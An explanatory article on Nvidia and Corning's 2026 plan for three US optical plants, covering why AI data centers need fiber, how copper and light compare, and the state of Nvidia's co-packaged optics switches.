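# Nvidia and Corning's plan for three US optical plants

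## What did Nvidia and Corning announce?

On 6 May 2026 the chip company Nvidia and the glassmaker Corning announced a multiyear partnership to expand US production of the optical links that connect computers in AI data centers. In a joint press release, the companies said that Corning will build three factories in North Carolina and Texas, and that the expansion will create more than 3,000 jobs. The plants will be part of Corning's manufacturing business, and Secard reported in *Corning to partner with Nvidia for three new factories* that Corning will hire the workers.

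Nvidia's contribution is mostly money. It paid $500 million for rights to Corning shares and can buy up to $2.7 billion more. A day after the announcement, Nellis (2026) reported in *Nvidia funds construction of Corning plants, in addition to equity investment* that Nvidia had also paid several billion dollars in advance to help fund the factories.

Nvidia, of Santa Clara, California, is the main seller of graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers use to train and run most AI models. Its sales depend on other companies' factories, which manufacture, assemble, package and test its products. In March 2026, before investing in Corning later that year, Nvidia invested $4 billion in Coherent and Lumentum, according to a CNBC story that Ubirata Online reposted. Both companies make lasers and other components that convert data between electrical signals and light.

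Corning, based in the New York town of the same name, marked its 175th anniversary the day after the announcement. Most major smartphone makers cover their screens with its Gorilla Glass, according to *Nvidia partners with Corning to build the fiber optic backbone* (Knight, 2026). The company invented low-loss optical fiber in 1970, and optical products are now its largest business. Corning's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to US regulators for the second quarter, lists optical communications sales of $2.07 billion, up 32% from a year earlier and 46% of the company's $4.51 billion total. Electronics glass and advanced optics together brought in $1.23 billion, and most of the rest came from products for cars, solar power and laboratories.

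Data centers account for much of this growth, and Corning already had large data-center customers before May. In January 2026 Meta committed to pay Corning up to $6 billion for fiber-optic cable through 2030. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that Corning was expanding a North Carolina factory to meet demand from Meta and other companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. According to Quartz, two more hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centers) had signed agreements of similar size and length by the time of the Nvidia announcement.

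### Fiber, cable and connectivity

Michael O'Day, who runs Corning's optical business, told investors on the day of the announcement, "We make the fiber, the cable and the connectivity," according to Fierce Network's *Corning to build 3 new optical plants in the U.S*. Fiber, cable and connectivity need separate definitions because much of the confusion about the deal comes from treating them as one thing.

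Optical fiber is a hair-thin strand of very pure glass that carries data as pulses of light. An optical cable is a bundle of many fibers in a protective jacket. Optical connectivity is Corning's name for the parts that turn fiber into working links: connectors, pre-assembled cables, and the housings that hold them. Data centers need many connectors because they have many short links between machines, and each link needs a connector at both ends.

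O'Day also called Corning a "passive" optical supplier, meaning its parts guide light but do not generate or process it. Chips work with electrical signals, so each end of an ordinary fiber link needs a transceiver, a module that turns electrical signals into light and back. Coherent and Lumentum work on that part of the link.

### Ten times the connectivity, half as much fiber again

The companies promised that Corning would increase its US manufacturing capacity for optical connectivity tenfold ("by 10x") and its US production capacity for fiber by "more than 50%".

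Many reports conflated the two figures. This was an easy mistake because the release puts the tenfold figure in the headline and the fiber figure only in the body. CNBC wrote that the factories would increase Corning's US "optical manufacturing capacity" tenfold, omitting the word "connectivity", which limits the claim. Quartz used the same broad phrase and left out the 50% figure for fiber. Mediafax's *Nvidia pregătește o tehnologie care ar putea schimba dezvoltarea inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian report that cites CNBC, wrongly gives the tenfold figure as the rise in Corning's US capacity to make optical fiber. That would be as much as eighteen times the promised increase.

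Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not clarify the figures in the CNBC interview that Nellis reported on. He spoke of US production capacity rising by "a factor of 10" without specifying what the factories would produce. Secard made the opposite mistake, giving only the 50% figure and applying it to fiber-optic cables. Fierce Network and Knight reported both figures correctly.

The companies attributed the tenfold and 50% increases to Corning's US expansion as a whole, and wrote that this expansion "includes" the three plants and the 3,000 jobs. Some of the new capacity and jobs could therefore come from existing sites. Several outlets, including Fierce Network, misread this and wrote that the three new plants will deliver the increases. Corning already had other construction under way, having broken ground on 31 March on the first of the facilities that the Meta deal is funding,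 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Corning to Build Three New Manufacturing Plants After $500 Million NVIDIA Investment* (2026). Nvidia and Corning did not explain whether capacity paid for by Meta counts toward the tenfold increase, the 50% increase, or neither.

### Are the plants only for Nvidia?

CNBC also described the three factories as "dedicated entirely to optical technologies for" Nvidia, and Mediafax repeated this. Tom's Hardware went further, writing that Nvidia will "assume control" of a significant part of American fiber production. The joint release supports neither statement. Corning seems to have preferred a looser description. In summarizing the CNBC story on its website, Corning (2026) described the plants as "dedicated to AI technologies", without specifying whose.

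One sentence in the release covers where the output will go. The companies wrote that Corning's expanded capacity will supply the optical connectivity that hyperscale data centers "use to deploy NVIDIA-accelerated computing at scale", but they did not identify the buyer. A data center's operator could order the fiber links from Corning, as Meta does, or Nvidia or a server maker could buy them and resell them as part of its own systems. Nvidia's say over the plants would vary greatly between these arrangements. The sentence also covers only connectivity, so it leaves open where the extra fiber will go, apart from whatever Corning uses in its own cables and assemblies.

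Quartr's *J.P. Morgan 54th Annual Global Technology, Media and Communications Conference summary* (2026), which condenses what Corning executives told investors later in May, describes Corning's customer agreements as non-exclusive, so Corning may supply other equipment and server makers. It also describes the new capacity as serving both the hyperscalers and Nvidia. This suggests that the three plants will not serve Nvidia alone, but the source is a summary, not a transcript, and the companies have not ruled out that Corning will reserve these plants for Nvidia and supply other customers from other sites.

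Nvidia has very probably reserved some of Corning's output as well as investing in the company, though how much is unclear. In its second-quarter filing, Corning recorded an advance deposit from an unnamed customer under a supply agreement that runs to 31 December 2029, and explained that such deposits let customers secure rights to its products. Corning also issued that customer a warrant, a right to buy its shares at a fixed price. The only warrants it recorded in the quarter were those of 6 May, so the customer is almost certainly Nvidia.

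### What the companies left out

The release names two states but no towns. Secard pointed out that the companies gave no cost estimate for the plants, and Knight found no timeline for building or opening them. When Broadband Breakfast asked Corning when the plants would be finished, a spokesperson did not immediately respond. Nearly seven months later, on 1 December 2026, NVIDIA listed Corning among the supply-chain partners that "are opening new factories", which could mean that the plants were still under construction or already operating.

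The release contains no financial terms, so Quartz and Knight reported that the companies had not disclosed any. Corning set out the terms of the share deal in a regulatory filing the same day, but the companies have still not disclosed purchase volumes. Quartr mentions "minimum capacity commitments" in the Nvidia agreement, which could mean either that Corning must keep a certain amount of capacity available or that Nvidia must pay for a certain amount whether it needs it or not. The first would be much riskier for Corning.

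The companies also did not specify what the plants will make. SiliconANGLE (2026) thought Corning's fiber-optic cables for servers were a likely candidate. CNBC guessed at something more ambitious, parts for co-packaged optics. This design moves the conversion between electricity and light out of the plug-in transceiver and into the same package as the chip. Fierce Network reported that Corning's chief executive, Wendell Weeks, linked the Nvidia deal to Corning's work on optical parts that sit close to GPUs and network switches at the investor event that day, which gives some support to CNBC's guess. The two guesses could both be right, since three plants can make more than one product and the release mentions fiber, connectivity and photonics (devices that generate, steer or detect light) together.

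The companies gave no baseline, which is the most important omission for judging their promises. They did not say how much Corning could make before, in what unit, or when it expects to reach the new level, for either fiber or connectivity. An outsider would need all three to check a claim of ten times the capacity. The unit for fiber is probably kilometers, which manufacturers can count. Connectivity covers connectors, finished cable assemblies and housings, and counting connectors might give a quite different multiple from counting assemblies or totaling their value in dollars. A tenfold rise from a small US base could also mean only a modest amount of new capacity.

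The executives' statements do not fill these gaps. Weeks called Nvidia's part in the plan "nothing short of extraordinary", and Huang spoke of reviving American manufacturing. These were promotional remarks, made on a day when Corning also presented higher long-term sales targets at the New York Stock Exchange and its shares rose by about 14%. In the legal text at the end of the release, Corning classes the capacity increases, the construction and operation of the plants and the new jobs as forward-looking statements, and warns that it cannot guarantee they will prove accurate. US companies routinely attach such warnings to their plans, so this one is no sign of special doubt. It does show that the three plants, the 3,000 jobs and both capacity increases were still only Corning's intentions on 6 May 2026.

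## Why do AI data centers need so much optical fiber?

AI data centers need so much fiber because thousands of GPUs work on the same calculation, and most of them sit too far apart for copper wires to link them at the necessary speed. An ordinary cloud data center mostly runs separate jobs, such as websites and databases, that each fit on one or a few servers. A large AI model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers or more, known as parameters, which do not fit on one GPU, so its developers have to divide them among many.

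During training, each GPU works on its own part of the model, its own share of the training text, or both. GPUs that share a layer of the model must combine their partial results before the next layer can start, which happens many times in each training step. At the end of the step, groups of GPUs that worked on different text must average their corrections to the parameters to keep every copy of the model identical. When a finished model runs across several GPUs, they must also combine results for every piece of text it generates.

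Slow links leave expensive GPUs idle. Suppose that 72 GPUs share a model with a trillion parameters, and that the correction to each parameter takes two bytes. Each GPU then holds about 28 gigabytes of corrections. Sending them once takes about 0.3 seconds at 800 gigabits per second, a common port speed in recent AI clusters, and about 22 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. Over 100,000 training steps, the sending adds up to roughly eight hours at the faster speed and 26 days at the slower one. Engineers can reduce the idle time by letting the GPUs compute while they send, but this couldn't make up for all 26 days.

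### Three networks

The scale-up network connects a group of GPUs so tightly that they work as one machine. In Nvidia's NVL72, that group is the 72 GPUs in a single rack. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) gives a length of 0.3 to about 30 meters for scale-up links across the industry, and well below 2 meters for those in the NVL72. The rack contains more than 5,000 copper cables totaling 3.2 km, so the average cable is about 64 cm long.

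Weeks, Corning's chief executive, told investors in July 2026 that scale-up links were "100% copper", according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *康寧 (GLW) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). This fits the NVL72 but probably not the whole industry. Huawei already connects 384 processors in one scale-up network, as Kohli and Teissier note, and that many processors need links between racks.

The scale-out network joins racks into a cluster. Its processors can be hundreds or even thousands of feet apart, according to NVIDIA's *Coherent Breaks Ground on Expanded Texas Facility, Scaling AI’s Optical Backbone*. The links are usually fiber with a transceiver at each end, although copper can still connect a GPU to a switch in the same rack. Switches forward data from one link to another, and large clusters need several layers of them.

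The third network, which suppliers call "scale-across", links buildings. It runs on fiber over distances from a few hundred meters on one campus to hundreds of kilometers between cities. Training clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs now extend into a second facility and need "hundreds of fibers" between the two, Helen Xenos of the network equipment maker Ciena said in the Fiber Broadband Association's *AI Data Center Boom Brings Massive Fiber Multipliers* (2026). One reason is that AI clusters use so much power that operators have to spread them over several data centers, Sameh Boujelbene, an analyst at the research firm Dell'Oro, said in Fierce Network's *Corning amps up data center focus with new fiber products*.

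Long routes also need amplifiers, typically every 100 to 120 km. Xenos said that with older equipment, which handled about four fiber pairs per rack, one customer would have needed 22 amplifier huts to support the new capacity. Ciena's new design handles up to 128 pairs per rack. On long routes, it is economical to send many colors of light down each fiber, each carrying its own data. Inside a data center, operators often find it cheaper to lay more fibers and use simpler transceivers, so short links can use more strands than long ones for the same amount of data.

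Definitions of these networks vary. In *Fiber Connectivity Powering Future AI Infrastructure Growth*, an article for Corning, Rhoney (2025) uses "scale out" for everything beyond the rack, including links between campuses. A figure for "scale-out fiber" may or may not include those links.

Most of the traffic stays on the scale-up network. Kohli and Teissier put its share of data-center bandwidth during training at more than 80%. Weeks's figures for Nvidia's forthcoming Vera Rubin Ultra GPU imply 90%, with 14.4 terabits per second for scale-up and 1.6 for scale-out. He also said that Corning's AI sales up to July came entirely from scale-out, so the current demand for fiber inside data centers comes mainly from the smaller part of the traffic.

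### Why copper's reach shrinks

A port sends its data over several parallel lanes. In each direction, a lane needs a pair of copper wires or, in a simple optical link, one fiber. Engineers can make a port faster by adding lanes or by speeding up each lane.

A faster electrical lane needs higher frequencies. With the usual method, in which each pulse represents two bits, a lane of 100 gigabits per second uses frequencies up to about 25 gigahertz, and a 200-gigabit lane up to about 50. Copper cables lose more of the signal at higher frequencies. The current crowds into a thinner layer at the surface of the wire, which raises the resistance and causes a loss that grows with the square root of the frequency. The insulation also absorbs more energy, and this loss grows roughly in proportion to the frequency. Doubling the data rate therefore multiplies the loss per meter, in decibels, by between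 1.4 and 2. If the receiver can tolerate only the same total loss as before, the cable has to be about 30% to 50% shorter.

Passive copper cables have a shorter reach at higher data rates. The Ethernet standard for 100-gigabit lanes provides for passive copper cables of about 2 meters. At 200 gigabits per lane, Kohli and Teissier put the limit just below 1 meter. Copper cables with built-in electronics can reach about 3 meters at that speed, but use more power.

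Light in glass avoids this problem because the data rate barely affects how much light the glass absorbs. The infrared light in a typical data-center fiber oscillates about 230 trillion times a second. Adding a 50-gigahertz signal shifts that frequency by only about 0.02%, and the glass is equally clear across such a narrow range. Kohli and Teissier put the absorption in single-mode fiber, the type with the narrowest core, below 0.3 decibels per kilometer, or less than half a percent of the light over 50 meters. By their figures, a 200-gigabit electrical signal loses 22 decibels, more than 99% of its power, between the processor and a socket at the edge of the circuit board. Light could travel more than 70 km through fiber before losing that much.

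Fiber's range is limited too, because pulses of light spread out as they travel and eventually blur together. In multimode fiber, which has a wider core and works with cheaper lasers, this spreading limits a 100-gigabit lane to about 150 meters. Single-mode links can reach several kilometers.

Copper remains in use because it needs less energy over short distances. Kohli and Teissier, who favor replacing it, estimate that a passive copper link at 200 gigabits per lane uses about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, including the electronics on the chips, compared with about 13.5 for an optical link with ordinary plug-in transceivers. Most of the optical link's energy goes to converting between electrical and optical signals at each end, so a longer fiber link uses little more energy than a short one. Co-packaged optics could reduce this energy use by shortening the electrical path.

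Corning's rule of thumb is that fiber becomes more economical than copper at "about 100 Gbps per meter", as Weeks puts it in Lightwave's *Corning sees growth opportunities in the hyperscaler data center’s scale-up segment* (2025). The rule makes sense if it multiplies speed by distance, so that fiber wins beyond 1 meter at 100 gigabits per second and beyond half a meter at 200. Read literally, the unit would wrongly imply that longer links favor copper. If Corning means the speed of each lane, the average cable in Nvidia's NVL72 is already past that point, and Nvidia still chose copper. Corning sells fiber, and its rule seems to put the changeover earlier than Nvidia, its largest potential customer, does.

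### An illustration: 100,000 GPUs

A simple calculation for a hypothetical cluster shows how quickly the strands add up. The cluster has three layers of switches and 100,000 GPUs, each with one 800-gigabit port on the scale-out network. There is no oversubscription, meaning that every layer has enough capacity for all the GPUs to send at full speed at once.

The GPUs need 100,000 links to the first layer of switches. To keep full capacity, the first layer needs another 100,000 links to the second, and the second another 100,000 to the third, for a total of about 300,000. If each link has eight 100-gigabit lanes, and each lane uses one fiber in each direction, a link needs 16 fibers and the cluster needs 4.8 million. At an average length of 50 meters, that is 240,000 km of fiber, enough to go around the equator six times.

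| Assumptions | Optical links | Fibers per link | Strands | Fiber at 50 m average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Three optical layers | 300,000 | 16 | 4.8 million | 240,000 km |
| Three optical layers, faster lanes | 300,000 | 8 | 2.4 million | 120,000 km |
| First layer copper | 200,000 | 16 | 3.2 million | 160,000 km |
| First layer copper, faster lanes | 200,000 | 8 | 1.6 million | 80,000 km |

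Eight fibers are enough if each lane runs at 200 gigabits per second, because the port then needs only four lanes. Transceivers that send several colors of light down one fiber could reduce the number further.

The first layer can stay copper if the switch is within a meter or two of the GPUs. Some racks already have a similar layout. At an investor event in early 2025, Corning's head of research, Claudio Mazzali, showed a Meta server rack in which the signal became light only at the network switch, according to Fierce Network's *Corning wants to cut copper out of the data center*. The table probably overstates how much fiber this saves, because first-layer links are the shortest. If they averaged 10 meters and the others 70, the overall average would still be 50 meters, but using copper for the first layer would save only 16,000 km of fiber instead of 80,000. That would still remove a third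 of the fiber strands and their connectors.

The number of switch layers matters as much. Weeks said in July that clusters need a third layer only above about 130,000 GPUs if each switch has 512 ports. Each first-layer switch uses half its ports for GPUs and half for the second layer, and each second-layer switch can connect to 512 first-layer switches. Two layers can therefore serve 512 × 256 GPUs, or 131,072. With these switches, the 100,000 GPUs in the example would need only two layers, and the fiber would fall to 160,000 km at the same average length. With 128-port switches, two layers can serve only 8,192 GPUs, so the example would need a third. Operators can also divide each GPU's fast port into several slower ones and connect them to parallel networks, which gives each switch more ports and can save a layer.

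For Corning, the number of fiber ends may matter as much as the length. The 4.8 million strands in the first row have 9.6 million ends, one for every 25 meters of glass. A 100-km route with 500 fibers between two data centers would use 50,000 km of fiber, about a fifth as much, but have only 1,000 ends at its terminals. This may help explain why Corning plans a much larger increase in connectivity than in fiber, although the companies have not given that reason.

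### Published estimates

Weeks has given the most detailed public figures for fiber per GPU. In StatementDog's transcript, he counts 8 fibers for Nvidia's Hopper generation of GPUs and 16 for its successor, Blackwell. Blackwell needed twice the bandwidth at the same lane speed, so it needed twice as many lanes. The next generation, Rubin, doubles both bandwidth and lane speed, so the count stays at 16.

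The example gives 48 strands per GPU because it counts 16 fibers in each of three layers, whereas Weeks derived his figures from the bandwidth of the GPU's own connection, so the two don't conflict. Weeks also said that moving from two layers to three adds 50% to the optical content per GPU, which matches a rise from 32 strands to 48.

Weeks's highest figure, 160 fibers per GPU, is for a hypothetical Vera Rubin Ultra system whose scale-up network is entirely optical. Of these, 144 fibers are for scale-up and 16 are for scale-out. Nvidia's announced design joins eight racks and uses both copper and fiber, so the real number will be lower. Weeks said he knew the share of optical ports but could not disclose it. He forecasts a much more modest rise by 2028, to between 1.3 and 1.5 times the present optical content per GPU.

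Estimates for whole data centers are harder to check. Corning's *Optical fiber makes artificial intelligence possible* says AI data centers need "over 10 times" as much fiber as traditional ones, but does not explain the calculation. Rhoney repeats the tenfold figure, also without giving a method. Duane Robbins, another Corning manager, described it to the Fiber Broadband Association as a tenfold increase in "fiber and pathways". All three statements come from Corning, so they do not independently confirm the figure.

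Other estimates are lower. Corning's *AI is here, and it needs glass* estimates that AI data centers need five times the optical connectivity that data centers "have today". IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Fiber Optic Boost* estimates that they need two to four times as much fiber cabling as traditional hyperscale data centers. Some of the disagreement may come from the units. One cable can hold hundreds of fibers, so the number of fibers can rise much faster than the number of cables. A comparison per building will also differ from one per rack or per processor, because AI data centers pack more computing into the same space.

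AI data centers clearly need more fiber, since their network layout alone requires many more fast links. How much more is uncertain, and the tenfold figure is best treated as a supplier's estimate. It is unrelated to the tenfold rise from 16 to 160 fibers per GPU in Weeks's hypothetical system, or to the planned tenfold increase in Corning's US connectivity capacity.

### Have Corning's sales outgrown GPU shipments?

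In October 2026, Weeks said that Corning's sales of products for generative AI had more than doubled from a year earlier, outpacing growth in GPU shipments (张, 2026, *康宁Q3核心销售额同比增长19%，光通信强劲增长44%，上调Q4销售指引至52亿-53亿美元*). 张 took this to mean that Corning is gaining value within the AI supply chain, not just growing with it. If the comparison is right, Corning's generative AI sales per GPU shipped rose over the year.

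That does not mean each GPU needed more fiber, because Corning was comparing dollar sales with GPU shipments, and dollar sales also depend on prices and product mix. A pre-assembled cable with connectors brings in more money than the same length of bare fiber. According to StatementDog's summary of the July call, Corning's executives said prices were rising because newer products were worth more to customers. Corning could also have taken sales from competitors, or customers could have bought fiber ahead of the GPUs it will connect.

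Weeks's figures make these explanations more plausible. The jump from 8 to 16 fibers came with Blackwell, which was already the main generation in 2025, and the move to Rubin adds none. An increase in fiber per GPU over the past year would therefore have to come mostly from larger clusters with more switch layers, or from the first optical scale-up links, which had not yet contributed to Corning's sales as of July. The report of Weeks's October statement does not include a growth rate for GPU shipments, so outsiders cannot tell how much Corning outgrew them by.

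## Will light replace copper inside Nvidia's machines?

So far, light has replaced copper only in the Nvidia switches that connect racks of GPUs. There it replaces a few centimeters of electrical wiring between the switch chip and the edge of the circuit board. Each GPU rack still contains thousands of copper cables. Nvidia plans to use light between racks in part of the scale-up network with its 2027 products, probably in small numbers. It still plans copper versions for 2028.

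Co-packaged optics in the switches between racks and an optical scale-up network are two different markets for Corning. The switches need about as much fiber as before, plus many more connectors. An optical scale-up network could multiply the number of fibers per GPU.

### From the chip to the fiber

Inside a switch chip, data moves on hundreds of slow electrical lines. Circuits at the chip's edge merge these into a few fast lanes, each carrying 200 gigabits per second in the newest switches. These circuits also deliberately distort each signal to cancel part of the damage it will suffer in the copper.

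With a plug-in transceiver, an electrical signal leaving the chip crosses the chip's package, the circuit board and a socket, losing about 22 decibels. A digital signal processor in the transceiver reconstructs the data, and a laser and its driver convert it into light, which enters the fiber. The transceiver at the other end reverses the process.

Kohli and Teissier estimate that getting the signal to the transceiver takes 3.5 picojoules per bit and that the transceiver uses about 10 more. For a port running at 800 gigabits per second, that is 2.8 watts to reach the transceiver and about 8 watts to run it.

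Co-packaged optics puts the converter, called an optical engine, next to the switch chip. This shortens the electrical path to millimeters and cuts the loss to about 4 decibels, so about 40% of the signal's power arrives. With so little loss, the signal no longer needs the transceiver's signal processor. In Nvidia's design, a laser in a separate module at the front of the switch sends a steady beam through a fiber to the package. Tiny silicon rings in the optical engine encode the data by varying the beam's brightness, and the light leaves through another fiber.

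Kohli and Teissier put the total for this design at about 8 picojoules per bit, or 6.4 watts for the same port. That is 41% less than with a plug-in transceiver.

Nvidia's own figures are more favorable. Its *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* compares plug-in interfaces that "often" draw 30 watts with co-packaged ones that draw "as low as" 9, and claims a 3.5-fold gain in power efficiency. It compares a typical case with a best case and does not give the interface's speed. Thirty watts would be plausible at 1.6 terabits per second, or about 19 picojoules per bit, but at 800 gigabits per second it would be nearly three times Kohli and Teissier's estimate. For its newer Ethernet switch, Nvidia claims a fivefold reduction in power per 1.6-terabit port.

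Some of the marketing figures give the same improvement in different units. In slides at a chip conference, Nvidia's networking chief, Shainer (2025), claimed "63X" better signal integrity. That matches the drop in signal loss from 22 decibels to 4, because 18 decibels is a factor of 63.

A customer's figures for a whole switch are the most useful check on Nvidia's claim. The cloud company Lambda installed an early unit, and its *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us* lists 3.95 kilowatts for the co-packaged switch and 7.0 for a standard one. That is a saving of 44%, or a 1.8-fold gain. The gain is smaller than Nvidia's because the switch chips also use a lot of power, which moving the optics does not reduce.

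The saving is 21 watts for each of the switch's 144 ports, which is also the difference between Nvidia's figures of 30 and 9 watts. But if those figures describe a 1.6-terabit interface, each interface serves two ports, and the optics explain only half of the saving. The rest would have to come from something else, such as fans, if the standard switch was air-cooled.

The result is worthwhile but modest for a data center's owner. Lambda calculates that a cluster of 10,368 GPUs, which needs 216 switches, would save 658 kilowatts, enough to power another 470 GPUs, or 4.5% more. In a cluster of 41,472 GPUs, which needs a third layer of switches, the saving would power 7.6% more GPUs.

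### Nvidia's photonic switches

Nvidia sells two families of switches with co-packaged optics. Quantum-X Photonics uses InfiniBand, a networking standard common in supercomputers. Its Q3450 model has 144 ports of 800 gigabits per second, liquid cooling, and 18 removable laser modules that each feed eight ports. Spectrum-X Photonics uses Ethernet, the standard in most other data centers. Its SN6810 model has 128 ports of the same speed, and the larger SN6800 combines four switch chips and has 512 ports.

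Both families were on the market by late 2026. Lambda was running the InfiniBand switch in production by June, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. On 16 November, Lambda announced that it had used the switches to connect more than 10,000 GPUs in Quebec, which it called the first large deployment of co-packaged optics (*Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches*, Photonics Online).

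The Ethernet switch came later, with shipments to selected partners starting around the beginning of June, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, TSMC start shipping next-gen CPO switches for AI data centers*. In mid-August Nvidia announced full production, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达官宣CPO交换机全面量产！硅光新时代来了？* (2026). "Full production" describes the state of the factory lines, not how many switches they make. In July the market researcher TrendForce warned that optical-engine yields, silicon photonics capacity and advanced packaging could all limit growth, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*.

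These switches serve the scale-out network, and the Ethernet family also serves scale-across links between buildings. Neither family carries NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up connection between the GPUs in a rack. A GPU's network adapter also still uses a plug-in transceiver. Lambda counts roughly 655,000 transceivers that co-packaged switches would make unnecessary in a data center with 128,000 GPUs, or about five per GPU. A link through three layers of switches has six ends per GPU, five of them on switches, so Lambda's count seems to exclude the one at the GPU.

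Nvidia is also still developing plug-in transceivers for switches. In October 2026 it and Cisco announced plans for a new type with lanes of 400 gigabits per second, twice the present speed. The two companies promise about 1.3 times the power efficiency of today's modules and emphasize that customers can keep their current way of working, according to Investing News Network's *NVIDIA and Cisco Introduce New Pluggable Optics Form Factor*. Nvidia evidently expects many customers to prefer transceivers for years to come.

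### What happens to the 5,000 copper cables?

The photonic switches do not replace the roughly 5,000 copper cables in each Nvidia rack, although some press reports suggested that the Corning deal would. Those cables belong to the scale-up network, which the switches are not part of. Nvidia's next rack design removes most of the cables, but their replacements are also copper.

That design, called Kyber, holds 144 GPUs instead of 72. heise's *Kyber Rack* describes it as a server platform without cables. The GPU boards and switch boards plug into opposite sides of a large circuit board, the midplane, whose copper tracks replace the cables. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) report in *Nvidia*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that some short copper cables remain inside the switch units. A rack of this size would need more than 20,000 cables if it used only cables, according to 龙 in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*.

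The scale-up network uses light only where its links have to leave the rack. Patel and colleagues sum up Nvidia's approach as using copper wherever possible and optics only when necessary. The table gives their reading of the company's March 2026 plans. The number in each system's name is the number of GPUs it connects, and the years are those Nvidia gave at the time.

| Generation | System | Scale-up links inside a rack | Scale-up links between racks |
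|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, 2026 | NVL72 | Copper | None |
| Rubin Ultra, 2027 | NVL72 | Copper | None |
| Rubin Ultra, 2027 | NVL144 (Kyber) | Copper | None |
| Rubin Ultra, 2027 | NVL576 (eight racks) | Copper | Light, in test volumes |
| Feynman, 2028 | NVL72 and NVL144 | Copper | None |
| Feynman, 2028 | NVL1152 (eight Kyber racks) | Probably copper | Light |

The last row is disputed. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told financial analysts that the NVL1152 would be "all CPO" (co-packaged optics), which would put light inside the rack as well. Patel and colleagues still expect copper between the GPUs and the switches, because of cost, reliability and the difficulty of manufacturing the alternative. In a keynote that week, Huang promised that with Feynman "we will scale up with both copper and co-packaged optics", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap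 with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). Nvidia used similar wording in its account of the event. Even the most optimistic official account therefore leaves customers a copper option in 2028.

These dates may slip. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber would arrive in 2028, more than a year late, because suppliers were struggling to make the midplane. This board has 78 layers, according to a technical analysis that 龙 cites. SemiAnalysis also expected problems with co-packaged optics to delay the eight-rack NVL576 or limit it to small numbers. Nvidia had worked on a stopgap joining two racks back to back with copper, but dropped it after cloud companies objected to its odd design and the work of maintaining it. James (2026) wrote in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* that this left the company without a proven way to scale Rubin Ultra beyond its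 current rack.

Nvidia replied that its roadmap had not changed, according to TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026). Huang had resigned from all his posts by 17 November, when Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, repeated that the roadmap was "on track". Huang had been one of the main promoters of co-packaged optics, and some in Taiwan's supply chain now wonder whether Feynman's specifications will change, 聯合新聞網's *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈* reports. This is speculation, and no announced change supports it.

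There is better evidence that copper is under strain. In October 2026 Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* reported that Nvidia had lowered the NVLink speed of its Rubin GPUs from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second, counting both directions. The new figure appears in Nvidia's own specifications. The signal was reportedly not clean enough at 56 gigahertz, so engineers had to reduce the frequency to 47. This setback strengthens the technical case for light, but Nvidia responded by accepting a 17% slower link and keeping the copper.

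### What could Corning supply?

A fiber company has little to sell inside an ordinary switch, because the fiber starts at the transceiver. In a co-packaged switch, the fiber starts at the chip package and runs to the front panel. The Q3450 has 144 ports with four lanes each, so it needs 1,152 of these fibers if every lane uses one in each direction.

These fibers add almost no length but many connections. In Lambda's cluster of 10,368 GPUs, the 216 switches would contain about 249,000 fibers. The cables outside the switches would contain about 166,000, since the cluster has 20,736 links of eight fibers each. If the internal fibers average half a meter and the external ones 50 meters, the internal fibers add only 1.5% to the length of glass. But they have one and a half times as many ends as the external fibers, and each end must be precisely aligned with a chip or another fiber.

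These connections need several kinds of parts. A small block at the package holds a row of fibers in line with the optical engine, and dense connectors at the front panel join the internal fibers to the cables outside. Other fibers bring in light from the laser modules. They usually have to preserve its polarization, the direction in which the light wave vibrates, because many silicon modulators work with only one direction. Glass waveguides, which are light paths made within a piece of glass, could also connect chips to fibers or replace some of the fibers in a crowded package.

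Corning has worked on this with several companies. Nvidia named it as a partner when it introduced the photonic switches in March 2025, and Weeks linked the Nvidia deal to such parts in May. In 2025 Corning also agreed to supply optical components for Broadcom's co-packaged switch, and announced that it was developing a detachable connector based on glass waveguides with the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries.

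None of this shows how much Corning sells for Nvidia's current switches. 张's *英伟达CPO交换机全面量产，AI数据中心迈入“硅光时代”！* describes the start of full production and lists the companies responsible for each main step. TSMC makes the photonic chips, SPIL packages and tests them, Lumentum and TFC supply laser components, and Foxconn assembles the switches. Corning is not on the list, but it may still supply fiber or connectors to one of these companies, since the list covers only the main steps.

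Nvidia's longer-term designs could also change how much fiber it needs. At a trade show in October 2026, its researchers described prototypes that put the optical engine even closer to the processor, on the silicon layer that connects the chips in a package. They also showed one fiber carrying eight colors of light at 32 gigabits per second each, or 256 in total, according to TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA Optics on Interposer*. Both are research, and Nvidia has not announced a product based on either. If the eight-color method replaced today's 200-gigabit lanes, the same traffic would need about a fifth fewer fibers.

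### The case against a fast change

The most developed criticism comes from Yi and Wilkerson (2026), in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics*. They accept that the technology works and saves energy per bit, but object that it ties together parts that operators used to buy, replace and upgrade separately. Although they present no new measurements, their argument covers most of the reasons for a data center's owner to wait.

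Repair is the most practical concern. Transceivers are among the parts that data centers replace most often, and a technician can swap one in minutes while the switch keeps running. If an optical engine inside the package fails, the owner may have to replace the package or the whole board. Nvidia keeps the lasers outside the package, in modules that technicians can remove. This addresses an important source of failures but not all of them, since Kohli and Teissier assume that lasers cause about 40% of the failures in an optical link. Each laser module in the Q3450 also feeds eight ports, so unless it contains a spare, one failure could interrupt eight links, whereas a failed transceiver would interrupt one or two.

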